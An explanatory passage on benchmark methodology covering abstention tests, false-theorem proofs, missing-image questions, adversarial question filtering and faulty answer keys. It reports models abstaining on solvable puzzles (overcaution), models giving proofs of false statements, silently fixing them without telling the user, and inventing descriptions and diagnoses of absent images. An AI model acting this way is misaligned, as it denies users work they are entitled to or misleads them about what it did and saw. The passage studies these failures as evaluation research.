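*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) includes both answerable and unanswerable questions. It draws more than 35,000 prompts from 20 datasets, including SQuAD 2.0 and FalseQA, and labels each by whether a model should abstain. The unanswerable ones include questions about unsolved problems, matters of taste or outdated facts, and questions with false premises or missing details. One asks how much of a drug to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, without stating the dog's weight.

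For three of the datasets, the researchers took mathematics and science problems and deleted everything before the final question. They also kept the originals, so each shortened problem has a complete version.

The researchers mainly report *recall*, another name for the hit rate. They check for excessive caution with *precision*, the share of a model's abstentions that were justified. Precision is related to the false alarm rate but also depends on the proportion of unanswerable questions. If half the questions were unanswerable, 76% of model A's abstentions would be justified. If nine in ten were unanswerable, 97% would be, even though A's behaviour would be the same.

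For most models, precision was close to 100% on most datasets, so their main fault was objecting too rarely. The average hit rate was 69% for GPT-4o and 71% for Qwen 2.5 32B, the best of the 20 models. Size made little difference. Versions of Llama 3.1 with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters had average hit rates of 66%, 64% and 68%.

Results varied widely between the datasets in these averages. Models recognised nearly all the unanswerable questions in a small set about unknowable things, but almost none in MediQ, a set of medical questions from which the researchers had removed the patient's details. MediQ also provides a list of possible answers, which may encourage a model to pick one.

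A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, judged whether each response was an abstention, and it agreed with human labels 88% of the time. Its instructions included the label showing whether the tested model should have abstained, with a warning not to rely on it. The label could still have biased the judge towards seeing abstentions where they were appropriate and missing them where they were not, making the results look better than they were.

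AbstentionBench is best known for its finding about reasoning, which came from comparing two reasoning models with the instruction-tuned models their developers had started from.

| Model | Answerable questions correct | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 78% | 66% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill (Llama 3.3 with reasoning training) | 81% | 46% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 75% | 71% |
| s1.1 (Qwen 2.5 with reasoning training) | 80% | 43% |

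The hit rate fell by 20 percentage points in one pair and 28 in the other. The "24%" in the paper's abstract is the average of these two drops in percentage points, which is more than a third of the original hit rate. Letting s1.1 reason for longer improved its answers to sound questions but left its hit rate unchanged or lower.

Other results in the paper suggest that this much harm is not inevitable. The researchers also tested the Tülu family of models at successive stages of training. The final stage, reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, lowered the average hit rate by only one or two points. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 had a hit rate of 66%, close to GPT-4o's. Telling models when to abstain also raised hit rates with little loss of precision.

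All 20 models date from early 2025 or before, but later work such as *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) also found that reasoning models fail to abstain.

Hit and false alarm rates also don't measure whether a model answers the answerable questions correctly. Arora and colleagues therefore report the shares of correct answers, abstentions and errors. They consider one training method better than another only if it produces at least as many correct answers and no more errors, and improves on at least one of the two.

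### Puzzles with one example removed

FalseQA consists of *matched pairs*, each an answerable and an unanswerable question that differ as little as possible. A strict scoring rule gives credit only when a model answers the answerable question and rejects the unanswerable one. If a model's decisions on the two questions were independent, it would pass H × (1 − F) of the pairs. Model A would pass 66.5% and Model B 76%, while a program that rejected every question would pass none.

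Majmudar and Filatova (2026) made such pairs in *Load-Bearing Context* from 53 United Kingdom Linguistics Olympiad puzzles. The puzzles give an average of 16 sentences in an unfamiliar language with English translations, and solvers work out the rules and translate new sentences. In a puzzle about Pali, an ancient Indian language, only the third example contains *hoti*, meaning "is". Without that example, solvers lack a word they need for two of the questions.

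To find the most important example in each puzzle, the researchers gave every example j a damage score:

D(j) = number of questions that need a word found only in example j

They then deleted the example with the highest score. In 46 of the 53 puzzles, this removed a word needed to answer at least one question. The other seven had enough repetition to remain solvable whichever example was deleted. For comparison, they also made versions with a random example deleted. They told three models to use only the examples provided and to write "N/A" when these were not enough.

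| Puzzles on which the model abstained or gave no output | Complete | Random example deleted | Most important example deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 15 | 15 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 abstained on almost as many complete puzzles as damaged ones. The damaged puzzles alone would have made it look like the best of the three models at noticing missing information. It abstained on both versions of only four puzzles, and on nine others it abstained on the complete version but answered the damaged one. If abstaining on a damaged puzzle counts as a hit and abstaining on a complete one as a false alarm, its rates of 28% and 25% give a d′ of about 0.1. Claude tops Arena's BullshitBench ranking, but here it could hardly tell complete puzzles from damaged ones.

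This comparison is rough. A deletion usually affects only a few of a puzzle's questions, so abstaining on the whole puzzle would often be wrong. Some abstentions on complete puzzles may also have been due to the puzzles' difficulty. Claude averaged about 40% on the complete puzzles it attempted.

The models did better when asked to judge a damaged puzzle rather than solve it. The researchers gave them the original puzzle, its answers and the damaged version, and asked whether those answers could still be worked out. Of the 46 puzzles with a necessary word missing, Gemini called 33 unsolvable, Claude 28 and GPT-5.4 23. Gemini also wrongly called one of the other seven puzzles unsolvable, a mistake the other models didn't make. Having the original made it easy to spot what was missing, so these results don't show that the models could have noticed this while solving the puzzle.

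Gemini also did at least as well on 21 damaged puzzles that it had called unsolvable as on the complete versions. On a puzzle about Cherokee, its score rose from 70% to 90%. The puzzles are public, so Gemini may have remembered some answers. It may also have inferred missing words from their parts, since the damage score counts a word as lost even if its stem and ending occur elsewhere. Some changes were probably due to chance, because each model attempted each version only once.

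The label "unanswerable" is therefore less certain for Majmudar and Filatova's puzzles than for computer-generated arithmetic. They compare their puzzles with TreeCut, a test whose problems a program builds from a chain of calculations. Removing a link from the chain always makes the problem unsolvable. Tests of ordinary questions can also be mislabelled, so a model can lose marks for not solving a problem that has no solution.

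### False theorems

A request to prove a false theorem has no correct direct answer. In *BrokenMath*, Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025) tested ten models on 504 such requests. They started from more than 600 problems from 2025 mathematics competitions, which most of the models were unlikely to have seen in training. GPT-5-mini used the official solutions to write plausible but false versions, and a medallist from the International Mathematical Olympiad edited them and discarded the bad ones.

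One original problem is to find the difference between the largest and smallest possible areas of a certain hexagon. In the false version, the model has to show that the difference is 40. Unlike the false assumption that eggs eat breakfast, this error takes some mathematics to notice.

A model acting as judge sorted the responses into four groups. The best responses disproved the statement and recovered the original theorem. Some only pointed out that the statement was false, and others proved the correct version without mentioning the change. The rest offered a proof of the false statement, which the researchers call *sycophancy*, meaning uncritical acceptance of what the user says. The judge agreed with human labels on 95% of 250 test responses.

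GPT-5 did best, giving false proofs for 29.0% of the statements, and DeepSeek-V3.1 did worst, at 70.2%. GPT-5's other 71% may overstate how often it pointed out errors, because correcting a statement without telling the user also counts as a success. BullshitBench is stricter and can fail a response even if it mentions the problem.

The researchers also gave the models the original problems, which GPT-5 solved 58.2% of the time. This is a useful control, but it doesn't measure the false alarm rate, because a model can fail to prove a true theorem without claiming that it is false.

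The controls help separate lack of skill from failure to object to a false statement. Among the proof problems, GPT-5 gave false proofs for 47.7% of the altered statements whose originals it couldn't prove, and for 21.5% of those whose originals it could. Weak mathematical ability therefore seems to explain some of these false proofs, but not all. For gpt-oss-120b, another OpenAI model, the two rates were almost equal, at 43.2% and 42.4%.

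Telling the models to check the statement first reduced DeepSeek-V3.1's rate of false proofs by 34.1 percentage points. This suggests that it had often been able to find the error but had not looked for it or had not acted on it. Most of the gain came from the model correcting the statement without telling the user what was wrong. Further training on examples of good responses helped less, reducing a small Qwen model's rate of false proofs from 55.6% to 51.0%.

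### Missing images

Many models accept images as well as text. A user who forgets to attach an X-ray, or whose upload fails, may ask a question that would be sensible if the image were there. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) collected questions about images in 20 categories and gave them to models without the images. They call it a *mirage* when a model describes the missing image without expressing any doubt.

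Each of the leading models the researchers tested, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, did this more than 60% of the time on average. When they added the kind of instructions common in benchmark testing, most models did it 90–100% of the time. The models invented details such as car number plates and expiry dates.

Invented answers about missing images could be dangerous in medicine. The researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro for diagnoses from five kinds of missing medical image, repeating each request 200 times. Many responses reported normal results or gave no diagnosis, but diseases were more common overall, including heart attacks and melanoma. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) offers an explanation. Training data never contain missing images, so a model may answer as if it had received the kind of image that usually accompanies the question. That image will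 often show a disease, since people tend to collect images that show something noteworthy.

A model's failure to notice a missing X-ray doesn't show how well it would interpret a real one. To find out how much models rely on images, Asadi and colleagues gave four models the questions from six standard benchmarks, with and without the images. On average, the models kept 70–80% of their accuracy when the images were missing. This ratio exaggerates how much they could work out from the text, because it includes lucky guesses. Suppose a model scores 60% with images and 45% without on questions with five options. It keeps 75% of its raw accuracy, but only 62.5% after subtracting the 20% expected from guessing from both scores.

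Researchers trained a text-only model with 3 billion weights on questions about chest X-rays, without the X-rays. On new questions from the same benchmark, it beat the leading models that could see the images and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Luck can't explain all of its correct answers, so the wording of the questions must have given away many of them. Such questions are not strictly unanswerable without the image, but a good response would still mention that the image is missing.

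A model also scored much lower when the researchers told it that there was no image and asked it to guess. A tester who uses this prompt to find out which questions need an image will therefore underestimate how many the model can answer without one.

It is harder to tell whether a model has used an image that is present. *Mirage Probes* (2026) compares a model's responses to the same question with and without the image to label those that seem not to depend on it. The label is only indirect evidence, since a model that examined the image could give the same answer it would have guessed without it.

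## Questions selected because a model fails them

AbstentionBench and BrokenMath select questions for something in the question itself, such as a missing fact or a false theorem. Other testers look at a model's answers and keep the questions it gets wrong. A critic may try prompts and publish the failures. Test-makers may have people write questions until they find some that a model gets wrong, or use an algorithm to remove questions that are easy for a model from an existing set.

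All of these are forms of adversarial selection, which changes what a score means. In the formula for a score, Σ p(x) · t(x), the strictest form sets the weight p(x) to 0 for every question the model answers correctly, so the model scores 0 however able it is. A model that answers 9,900 of 10,000 questions correctly and a model that answers 2,000 correctly both score 0 on the questions they failed.

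Questions could be selected in the same way to make a person fail. In *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, Samuel Bowman (2021) points out that careful annotators often disagree about matters of judgement, so even a perfectly qualified person will sometimes differ from the majority. A test made up of only those cases would give that person a score of 0%.

### The 157 tests of GPT-3

In August 2020, Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis wrote *GPT-3, Bloviator* for *MIT Technology Review*. They included six prompts that GPT-3 continued badly. In one, "you" absent-mindedly pour a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice, can't smell anything because of a cold, and drink it. GPT-3 continued: "You are now dead." Marcus and Davis concluded that GPT-3 has only "the dimmest sense" of what words mean.

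*Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* (Marcus and Davis, 2020) gives the full record of 157 tests. Their colleague Douglas Summers-Stay ran the tests because OpenAI had not given Marcus and Davis access to GPT-3. He ran nearly every prompt twice, once at temperature 0 and once at a more random setting. Marcus and Davis graded 71 of the continuations as successes, 70 as failures and 16 as flawed.

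They also called these numbers "essentially meaningless". They had designed the prompts to be difficult, and some were near-duplicates. They had also tried the prompts beforehand on AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on some version of GPT-3, and discarded every prompt the game handled reasonably. They kept no record of the discarded prompts.

One blogger replied that there might have been 100 unrecorded successes for every recorded failure. The blogger added that the published list would have contained only failures if AI Dungeon and GPT-3 had been exactly the same program. Some invented figures show how much the missing record could change GPT-3's success rate. The 157 tests used about 80 different prompts, so a 45% success rate corresponds to about 36 of them. Suppose GPT-3 would have succeeded on 90% of the discarded prompts. Its success rate on every prompt that Marcus and Davis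 thought up would then be 54% if they had discarded 20 prompts, and 86% if they had discarded 800.

The blogger also objected to the grading. In one prompt, a diner without a spoon tries to drink soup using a pair of eyeglasses. GPT-3 had the diner ask a neighbour to share a spoon, and Marcus and Davis marked this as a failure because nobody does that in a restaurant. But a story in which someone tries to drink soup with eyeglasses may well continue strangely. Other failures are harder to excuse. At the more random setting, GPT-3 wrote that a child whose mother was in Barcelona and whose father was in Tokyo was born in Tokyo, though it got this right at temperature 0.

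Marcus and Davis had a good reason to look for failures. They knew that rewording could help, because GPT-3 chose correctly when they presented the grape juice problem as a choice between a dangerous mixture and a safe one. But they reply in *GPT-3, Bloviator* that nobody knows in advance which wording will work. Someone who wants advice about mixing drinks could therefore get a wrong answer, even if GPT-3 would have answered a different wording correctly.

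This argument is about performance, and a search for failures suits it well. A few absurd continuations of ordinary prompts are enough to show that GPT-3 was unsafe to rely on without checking, and discarded successes would not change that. But the article also claims that GPT-3 never infers anything about the world from the words it has read. That claim is about competence, and it needs an explanation other than inference for GPT-3's 71 successes, which came on prompts that a close relative had failed. Someone who read only the article could not see this difficulty, because the screening on AI Dungeon is mentioned only in the separate record.

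In *Some more GPT-3 Experiments*, Davis (2022) called his results "somewhat cherry-picked for failure". He disclosed that he had omitted about ten correct answers on one story, which lets readers correct for the omission.

Davis also varied his new examples. He told GPT-3 that Sally's cow had died yesterday and asked when it would be alive again, adding the instruction "Let's think step by step". GPT-3 answered that a new cow must be born, so it would take nine months. But when he asked whether the cow would *ever* be alive again, GPT-3 answered no. Only the first question assumes that a dead cow will come back to life. Because Davis included the success alongside the failures, readers can see that this false premise caused at least part of the trouble.

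### Retesting old failures

In June 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander tried some of Marcus's prompts on a newer version of GPT-3. His post, *My Bet*, describes a cycle in which a critic shows that a model fails at simple tasks, a bigger model does them easily, and the critic finds slightly harder ones. He counted between five and seven correct answers to nine prompts that GPT-2 had failed. He then ran the six failures from *MIT Technology Review*. The new model got four right, and he gave half credit for a continuation in which a lawyer wears a bathing suit to court but recognises that this is not normal court attire.

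Retesting only failures makes improvement look larger than it is. Suppose a model answers each of 100 questions correctly half the time, at random. On the first run it fails about 50. If a tester reruns only those 50, the model will get about 25 right, so its success rate on them rises from 0% to 50% although the model has not changed. If the tester also reran the 50 successes, about 25 would become failures. Statisticians call this *regression to the mean*, and it happens because results selected for being extreme are partly due to luck, which does not carry over to the next run.

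The size of the effect depends on how much the answers vary. If pᵢ is the probability that the model answers question i correctly, the expected success rate when the same model retakes the questions it failed is:

Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) ÷ Σ (1 − pᵢ)

If a model has a 50% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly, its expected success rate when retested on the ones it failed is 25 ÷ 50, or 50%. If it instead has a 90% chance on half the questions and a 10% chance on the other half, the rate is 9 ÷ 50, or 18%. If it always gives the same answer to the same question, the rate is 0 and any improvement is real. A model at temperature 0 comes close to this if the prompt stays the same. But a slightly different version of the model may answer a borderline question differently without being any better overall.

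The 2020 record shows that the six printed failures were partly due to luck. On a prompt about getting a table through a doorway, GPT-3's answer at temperature 0 was to saw the door in half. At the other setting, its answer was to take the table apart, which Marcus and Davis marked as a success. On a prompt about stirring lemonade with a cigarette, it succeeded at temperature 0 but digressed about a cremation association at the other setting. For both prompts, the article printed only the failure. At least two of Alexander's four clear improvements were therefore on prompts that the old model had already got right once. A new model with only an even chance on each of the six prompts would have got four or more right 34% of the time.

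Davis and Marcus (2022) responded in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3* by rerunning the whole set of 80 prompts on text-davinci-002, the instruction-tuned version of GPT-3.

| Grade | Share of the 157 tests in 2020 | Share of the 80 tests in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 45% | 50% |
| Flawed | 10% | 10% |
| Failure | 45% | 40% |

Because they included questions that GPT-3 had previously answered correctly, they could also see where it had gotten worse. In 2020, it correctly answered that if two of six frogs leave a log and three others join, there are seven. In 2022, it answered five. They wrote that Alexander's method could detect improvement but not deterioration.

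The rerun is a fairer comparison than Alexander's, but it doesn't show that progress was slight. With so few tests, the margin of error on the difference is about 13 percentage points either way, so the results are compatible with anything from a 9-point fall to an 18-point rise. The strict grading also hid some of the change. Davis and Marcus noticed that the new version gave far fewer bizarre answers and mostly stuck to the subject. When soup spilled over the diner's clothes, the model sensibly suggested asking for a spoon, but then added that the diner could ask for a fork if there were no spoons. They graded this a failure, as they had a 2020 continuation that drifted into punching car windows.

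In *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, Marcus agreed with Alexander that the probability of a correct answer to any given example had probably gone up, but he thought the result on six prompts might have been a fluke. He cared more about whether the same general kinds of failure recurred than about the particular prompts he and Davis had tried. This standard is reasonable, but it also applies to his own tests, since a few dozen selected prompts are weak evidence of a general weakness. Marcus partly conceded this, writing that such limited access could give them only "a pretty good hunch".

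He also offered to bet that, with unrestricted access to GPT-4, he and Davis would find many failures of reasoning within a day. Two experts could do that with almost any model that makes mistakes, so winning the bet would reveal little about GPT-4 in particular. His guess that GPT-4 might produce fewer "absolute howlers per attempt" than GPT-3 was more informative, and testing it requires counting the attempts.

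Soon after GPT-4 came out in March 2023, the forum post *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs* reported that it solved 15 of Marcus's problems that GPT-3 had failed. Regression to the mean can't plausibly explain this improvement. Even if GPT-3 had an 80% chance of solving each problem, it would have solved all 15 on a rerun only 3.5% of the time.

But memorisation might explain GPT-4's success. A reader of *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs* strongly suspected that OpenAI had put these well-known problems into the training data. Another replied that GPT-4 did just as well when he changed a couple of the examples. That is a small sample, but it is better evidence than the 15 originals. In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, part of a later exchange about image generators, Marcus called it a mistake to conclude anything from specific prompts that had been public for years. That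 is too strong, because a failure on an old prompt would still be informative.

Selection can also make a model look better than it is. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) examines leaderboards, where the top-ranked model is likely to have been lucky as well as good, so its score overstates its ability. To test a correction for this, the researchers randomly split each benchmark's questions in half 200 times, each time ranking the models on one half and scoring the selected models on the other. The correction removed much of the error.

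A similar precaution would have settled most of the argument about Alexander's retest. A tester could run the old model once to find the questions it fails, then run it on those questions again. The tester should compare the new model's success rate with the old model's rate on that second run, not with zero.

### Deleting the easy questions

Unlike critics, researchers who filter questions with an algorithm usually want to remove those whose writers left accidental clues to the answer. For example, a worker asked to write a sentence that contradicts another may often add "not", and a program can learn to pick "contradiction" whenever it sees that word. AFLite, short for "light-weight adversarial filtering", is a method for removing such questions.

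*WinoGrande* (2019) introduced the method for a set of questions about what a word refers to. Its predecessors include the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too large", where a reader has to decide whether "it" is the trophy or the suitcase. AFLite works as follows:

1. The researchers train a language model on a small sample of the questions, then discard the sample. For *WinoGrande* they used 6,000 of 53,000 questions and a model called RoBERTa.
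2. They use this model to turn every remaining question into a list of numbers.
3. They split the questions at random and train a simple classifier on one part, so that it learns to predict the answer from the numbers. The classifier then predicts the answers to the questions in the other part. They repeat this many times with different splits.
4. Each question gets a *predictability score*, the share of these predictions that were correct. If classifiers predicted the answer to a question 40 times and were right 34 times, the score is 0.85.
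5. The researchers remove the questions with the highest scores, up to a fixed number per round and only if the scores reach a chosen threshold.
6. They repeat steps 3 to 5 until few questions exceed the threshold or the set has shrunk to its intended size.

AFLite is based on the idea that a simple classifier can't reason, so if it keeps getting a question right, something in the question must give the answer away. According to *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (2020), AFLite's advantage over earlier methods is that it can remove clues nobody knew about.

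But the classifier works from numbers that RoBERTa, a much more capable model, has computed from the question. If RoBERTa has identified the trophy as the thing that is too large, its numbers may reflect this, and the simple classifier only has to extract the answer. AFLite would then delete the question because RoBERTa understood it. The predictability score can't distinguish this case from one where the question contains an accidental clue.

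*Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) examined what such filtering does to a test. The models are now old, with at most 1.5 billion weights and no GPT-3 among them, but readers can understand how the filter affected them without knowing how good they were. Using four existing question sets, the researchers made each of 18 models the filter in turn and tested all 18 on the questions that remained. They trained the classifiers only on separate questions, so that the test questions could not influence them.

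In one of the sets, MNLI, a model must decide whether one sentence implies a second, contradicts it or does neither, so guessing gives about 33%. Most of the models scored between 80% and 90% on the full set. After the researchers filtered it with the strongest model, none scored above 45%. Anyone who saw only the second result might conclude that these models could barely do the task. On two sets of multiple-choice questions about everyday situations, scores fell less and most models stayed well above chance.

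The order of the models changed from one filter to another, especially on MNLI with a strong filter, when they all scored between about 35% and 45%. This makes the filtered tests less useful for ranking models, which a test can otherwise do even when its scores are too low to take literally. Part of the change in order is noise. If 1,000 questions remained, each score would have a standard error of about 1.5 points, and with 18 models in a range of 10 points, many would change places by chance.

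The filter also lowered some models' scores more than others', which noise alone doesn't explain. When Phang and colleagues tested models on questions filtered using the same model, the model typically fell several places in the ranking, and no model rose. A new model could therefore beat an older one on such a test simply because the test-makers had used the older one as the filter.

The filter also selected questions that divide people. Five annotators had labelled each MNLI question in the test, and a question counted as valid if at least three agreed. Stronger filter models left questions on which the annotators had agreed less. Some of those questions may be difficult, while others are ambiguous or have the wrong answer in the key. If three people chose one answer and two chose another, a model that gives the minority answer gets no credit, even though many people read the sentences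 that way.

Filtering can also fail to remove the clues. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) reports a test of this with legal multiple-choice questions. The researchers hid each question and showed the model only the possible answers, so it should have done little better than guessing. They filtered the set until Claude Haiku 4.5 got only 20.4% right this way. GPT-5.6, which was not used in the filtering, got 51.5% of the same questions right without seeing them. The answer options still contained substantial clues that only the better model could use.

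### Writing questions until a model fails

Test-makers can also collect new questions by having writers try them on a model and keeping the ones it gets wrong. Crowdworkers did this for ANLI, a set of sentence pairs like those in MNLI, in three rounds against successively better-trained models. When Phang and colleagues tested models on ANLI, RoBERTa-Large, the type of model that workers had written against in the last two rounds, did worst, scoring well below chance. Most other models scored at about chance, and only the largest did better.

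Three benchmarks often cited as evidence of language models' limitations use filters of this kind, some stricter than others.

TruthfulQA, which Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans released in 2021, tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, such as the belief that cracking one's knuckles causes arthritis. The researchers wrote questions that they expected some people to get wrong, tried them on the largest version of GPT-3 and dropped most of those it consistently answered correctly, which left 437. They then used what they had learned to write 380 more, which they didn't try on the model first. With the most helpful prompt, GPT-3 was truthful on 58% of the 817 questions, compared with 94% for people.

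The researchers chose both the subject and more than half of the questions to make GPT-3 fail, so the 58% doesn't measure how often it tells the truth in general. Larger models also tended to be less truthful than smaller ones. The filter can't fully explain this, because the same was true of GPT-J, a model from another organisation that the researchers hadn't used to filter questions.

**SimpleQA**, which OpenAI released in October 2024, contains 4,326 short factual questions. The people who wrote them saw four responses from OpenAI's models, mostly versions of GPT-4, and had to write a new question unless at least one of the four was wrong. This sounds lenient, but it removes easy questions very efficiently. If a model answers a question correctly with probability p, and the four responses are independent, the question survives with probability:

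1 − p⁴

Suppose a filter rejects a question only when all four of a model's responses are right. A question the model gets right 95% of the time would survive 19% of the time, and one it gets right 30% of the time would survive 99% of the time. In a pool with equal numbers of both, the model would score 62.5% before filtering. After filtering, about 84% of the questions would be the harder kind, and the model would score about 40% if it answered them again. These probabilities are invented, but they show how such a filter can lower a score by more than 20 points.

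At launch, GPT-4o scored 38%. The writers had not tried their questions on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but it scored only 29% and abstained on about a third of them. The questions were therefore obscure enough to be hard for a model that the filter had not targeted.

**Humanity's Last Exam** has the strictest filter. The Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI released this set of 2,500 expert-level questions in January 2025. Specialists submitted questions through a website that tried each one on several leading models. A question with an exact answer passed only if every model got it wrong, while a multiple-choice question could pass if one model got it right, to allow for lucky guesses. Human experts then reviewed the questions that passed.

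GPT-4o scored about 3% and OpenAI's reasoning model o1 about 9%. The organisers acknowledged that the filter, which had used both models, was designed to produce scores near zero. They attributed the correct answers largely to inconsistency, because a model that fails a question once may get it right on another try. This is another example of regression to the mean, and it's why they warned against treating small changes near zero as progress.

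Unlike Marcus and Davis, the organisers also recorded how many questions were tried. They logged more than 70,000 attempts to submit a question, and the models failed about 13,000 of them. Specialists who were trying to write questions the models couldn't answer therefore failed about four times in five. This proportion is rough, because some attempts were probably revisions of the same question, but it gives a very different impression of the models from a score of 3% or 9%.

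The exam was still hard in its own right. DeepSeek-R1 came out too late for the organisers to use it as a filter, but it also scored only about 9%.

| Benchmark | What the filter required | Score at launch | Later score |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | GPT-3 failed most of the first 437 questions | GPT-3: 58% | GPT-4: about 60% on a multiple-choice version (2023) |
| SimpleQA | At least one of four responses was wrong | GPT-4o: 38% | GPT-4.5: 62.5% (February 2025) |
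| Humanity's Last Exam | All models failed, or all but one on multiple choice | o1: about 9% | Claude Opus 4.6: 40%, or 53% with tools such as web search (February 2026) |

The two figures for TruthfulQA are not comparable, because one comes from choosing answers from a list and the other from writing them. Developers now seldom report TruthfulQA results for their leading models. Google has published a corrected set of 1,000 SimpleQA questions, and in November 2025 it reported that Gemini 3 Pro scored 72.1% on them.

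Regression to the mean doesn't explain the later gains on Humanity's Last Exam, because the launch scores came from a fresh run after the filtering. The 3% and 9% already include questions that models failed by chance during filtering and then answered correctly. But some of the rise may have come from testing new models in place of the ones the filter targeted. A new model with the same overall ability as o1 but a different pattern of mistakes would probably have scored somewhat higher. DeepSeek-R1's score was similar to o1's, which suggests that this effect was small, at least for the models of early 2025.

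### Underclaiming, and what trick questions are good for

When people forget about the filter, they may conclude that models are worse than they are. Bowman calls this *underclaiming*. One of his examples is a paper that used ANLI results to say that language models do not take account of negation. ANLI's writers had left out the sentences that the models got right, so the results could show that some models failed on some sentences with negation, but not how often. He also criticises a 2021 paper by Emily Bender and colleagues for presenting AFLite as a careful way to remove misleading clues, and for citing the resulting low scores as evidence that models do not understand language at all.

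A failure can also mislead when it is cited after models have improved. In 2017, Robin Jia and Percy Liang added a distracting sentence to the paragraphs in SQuAD, the reading test that SQuAD 2.0 later extended. One of the best systems fell from 81 to 39 out of 100, although the extra sentences did not fool people. By 2019 a newer model, XLNet, scored 69 on the same altered paragraphs. Yet Bowman found papers from 2020 that cited the 2017 result as a fact about "current deep learning systems". He suggests that researchers seldom test whether newer models still fail in the same way, while developers have a strong incentive to show that earlier successes still hold.

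He gives two main reasons why underclaiming does harm. A company that can see its system working will stop trusting researchers who insist that it doesn't, and may then ignore their warnings about bias as well. People who believe models can do very little also have no reason to prepare for the effects of models that can do a lot. He recommends that anyone who reports a failure state which model failed, whether it is much weaker than the best available, and whether the test was designed to trick that model or one like it.

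Adversarial questions are still useful, because an average score can completely hide a weakness if the questions that expose it are rare. In the experiment by Jia and Liang, a score of 81 on ordinary paragraphs did not reveal that one extra sentence could halve it. Suppose a medical chatbot answers 99% of questions correctly, and the 1% it gets wrong are all the questions in which a patient mentions taking two particular drugs together. A random sample of 100 questions would contain on average one such question, and the tester would probably dismiss the error as a slip. Someone deliberately trying to break the chatbot could find the pattern in an afternoon.

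In *Why Adversarially-Collected Test Sets Don't Work as Benchmarks*, Bowman accepts much of this. He thinks adversarial questions are promising for training models, analysing their behaviour, and comparing the robustness of a known group of models. But he objects to using them as the benchmark itself, because making a test harder doesn't necessarily make it more representative of the task. He recommends that test-makers decide which abilities matter, hire careful people to write a representative sample of questions, and check every one. If they want difficult questions, they can select ones that hurried or unqualified people get wrong, which doesn't single out any model.

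Adversarial search can then provide the hypothesis for a fairer test. GPT-3's answer to Davis's question about the dead cow suggests that it answered any question beginning "When will" as if the event would happen. To test this, a tester could write 50 new questions about things that can't be undone, such as when a burnt letter will be readable again, and 50 about things that can, such as when a closed shop will be open again. The tester would write all 100 before trying any on the model, and would report every answer. Because the tester would not have selected the questions based on the model's mistakes, its hit rate and false alarm rate would measure how general the weakness is.

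## Faulty questions counted as failures of the model

A tester who collects questions that a model was marked wrong on will also collect faulty questions. A *faulty question* has a wrong answer key, a missing condition or no solution, although its writers believed it was sound. The grader marks a correct response to it as wrong, so the score sheet doesn't distinguish it from a question that was too hard for the model.

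Suppose a set of 1,000 questions contains 50 faulty ones, and the grader always marks the model wrong on these. A model that answers 90% of the 950 sound questions correctly fails 95 of them, plus the 50 faulty ones. Faulty questions are only 5% of the set, but they make up 34% of this model's failures. A better model that gets 98% of the sound questions right fails just 19 of them and the same 50 faulty ones, so 72% of its failures are faulty. If f is the share of faulty questions in the set and a is the model's accuracy on the sound ones, the share of faulty questions among its failures is:

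f ÷ [f + (1 − f)(1 − a)]

This share approaches 1 as a approaches 1, however small f is. The remaining failures of a very strong model may therefore be due mostly to faulty questions.

Faulty questions distort total scores less. The two models would score 85.5% and 93.1% instead of 90% and 98%, and the better one would still be ahead. But if the test-makers kept only the questions that the first model failed, they would have a set of 145 questions, a third of them faulty, on which no model could score more than 66%.

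### Four audits

Since 2025, auditors have found many faulty questions in four well-known tests.

| Test | Auditor | What the auditor examined | Share found faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | FutureHouse | 321 chemistry and biology questions | About 29% |
| SWE-bench Verified | OpenAI | 138 problems that its model o3 did not solve consistently | At least 59.4% |
| SWE-bench Pro | OpenAI | 731 tasks, 286 of them closely | 27% to 34% |
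| FrontierMath | Epoch AI | All 350 problems | 42% |

The percentages are not comparable because OpenAI looked only at likely failures in SWE-bench Verified, where faulty questions should be common, while Epoch AI went through its whole set.

Humanity's Last Exam accepted questions only if leading models failed them. FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, checked the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions with one of these agents and some outside experts. Ríos (2025) reports in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* that published research contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%, while the other 20% depended on interpretation. Ríos attributes the errors to the selection rule. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, reviewers also spent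 only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check its accuracy fully, which probably contributed to the errors.

The question writers need not have been unusually careless. If 29% of the roughly 13,000 questions that the models answered wrongly were faulty, and the models answered every faulty question wrongly, then only about 5% of the 70,000 attempted questions were faulty. This is a rough estimate, because other subjects may have fewer errors than chemistry and biology, and reviewers rejected many of the 13,000.

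FutureHouse had an interest in the result because the audit advertised its agent. Scale AI, which had helped create the exam, had the opposite interest. It ran its own check and reported an error rate of 18%, which rose to 25% if one dissenting expert was enough to count a question as doubtful. Much of the disagreement between the two companies therefore seems to come from how many experts must object before a question is counted.

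A later edition, *HLE-Verified* (2026), sorts the exam's defects into errors in the question, in the official answer and in the worked solution. Some questions lack a necessary condition, and later theoretical results have invalidated others. Errors in the worked solution matter less for scoring, because if a solution contains a redundant step but reaches the right answer, a model that gives this answer still gets credit.

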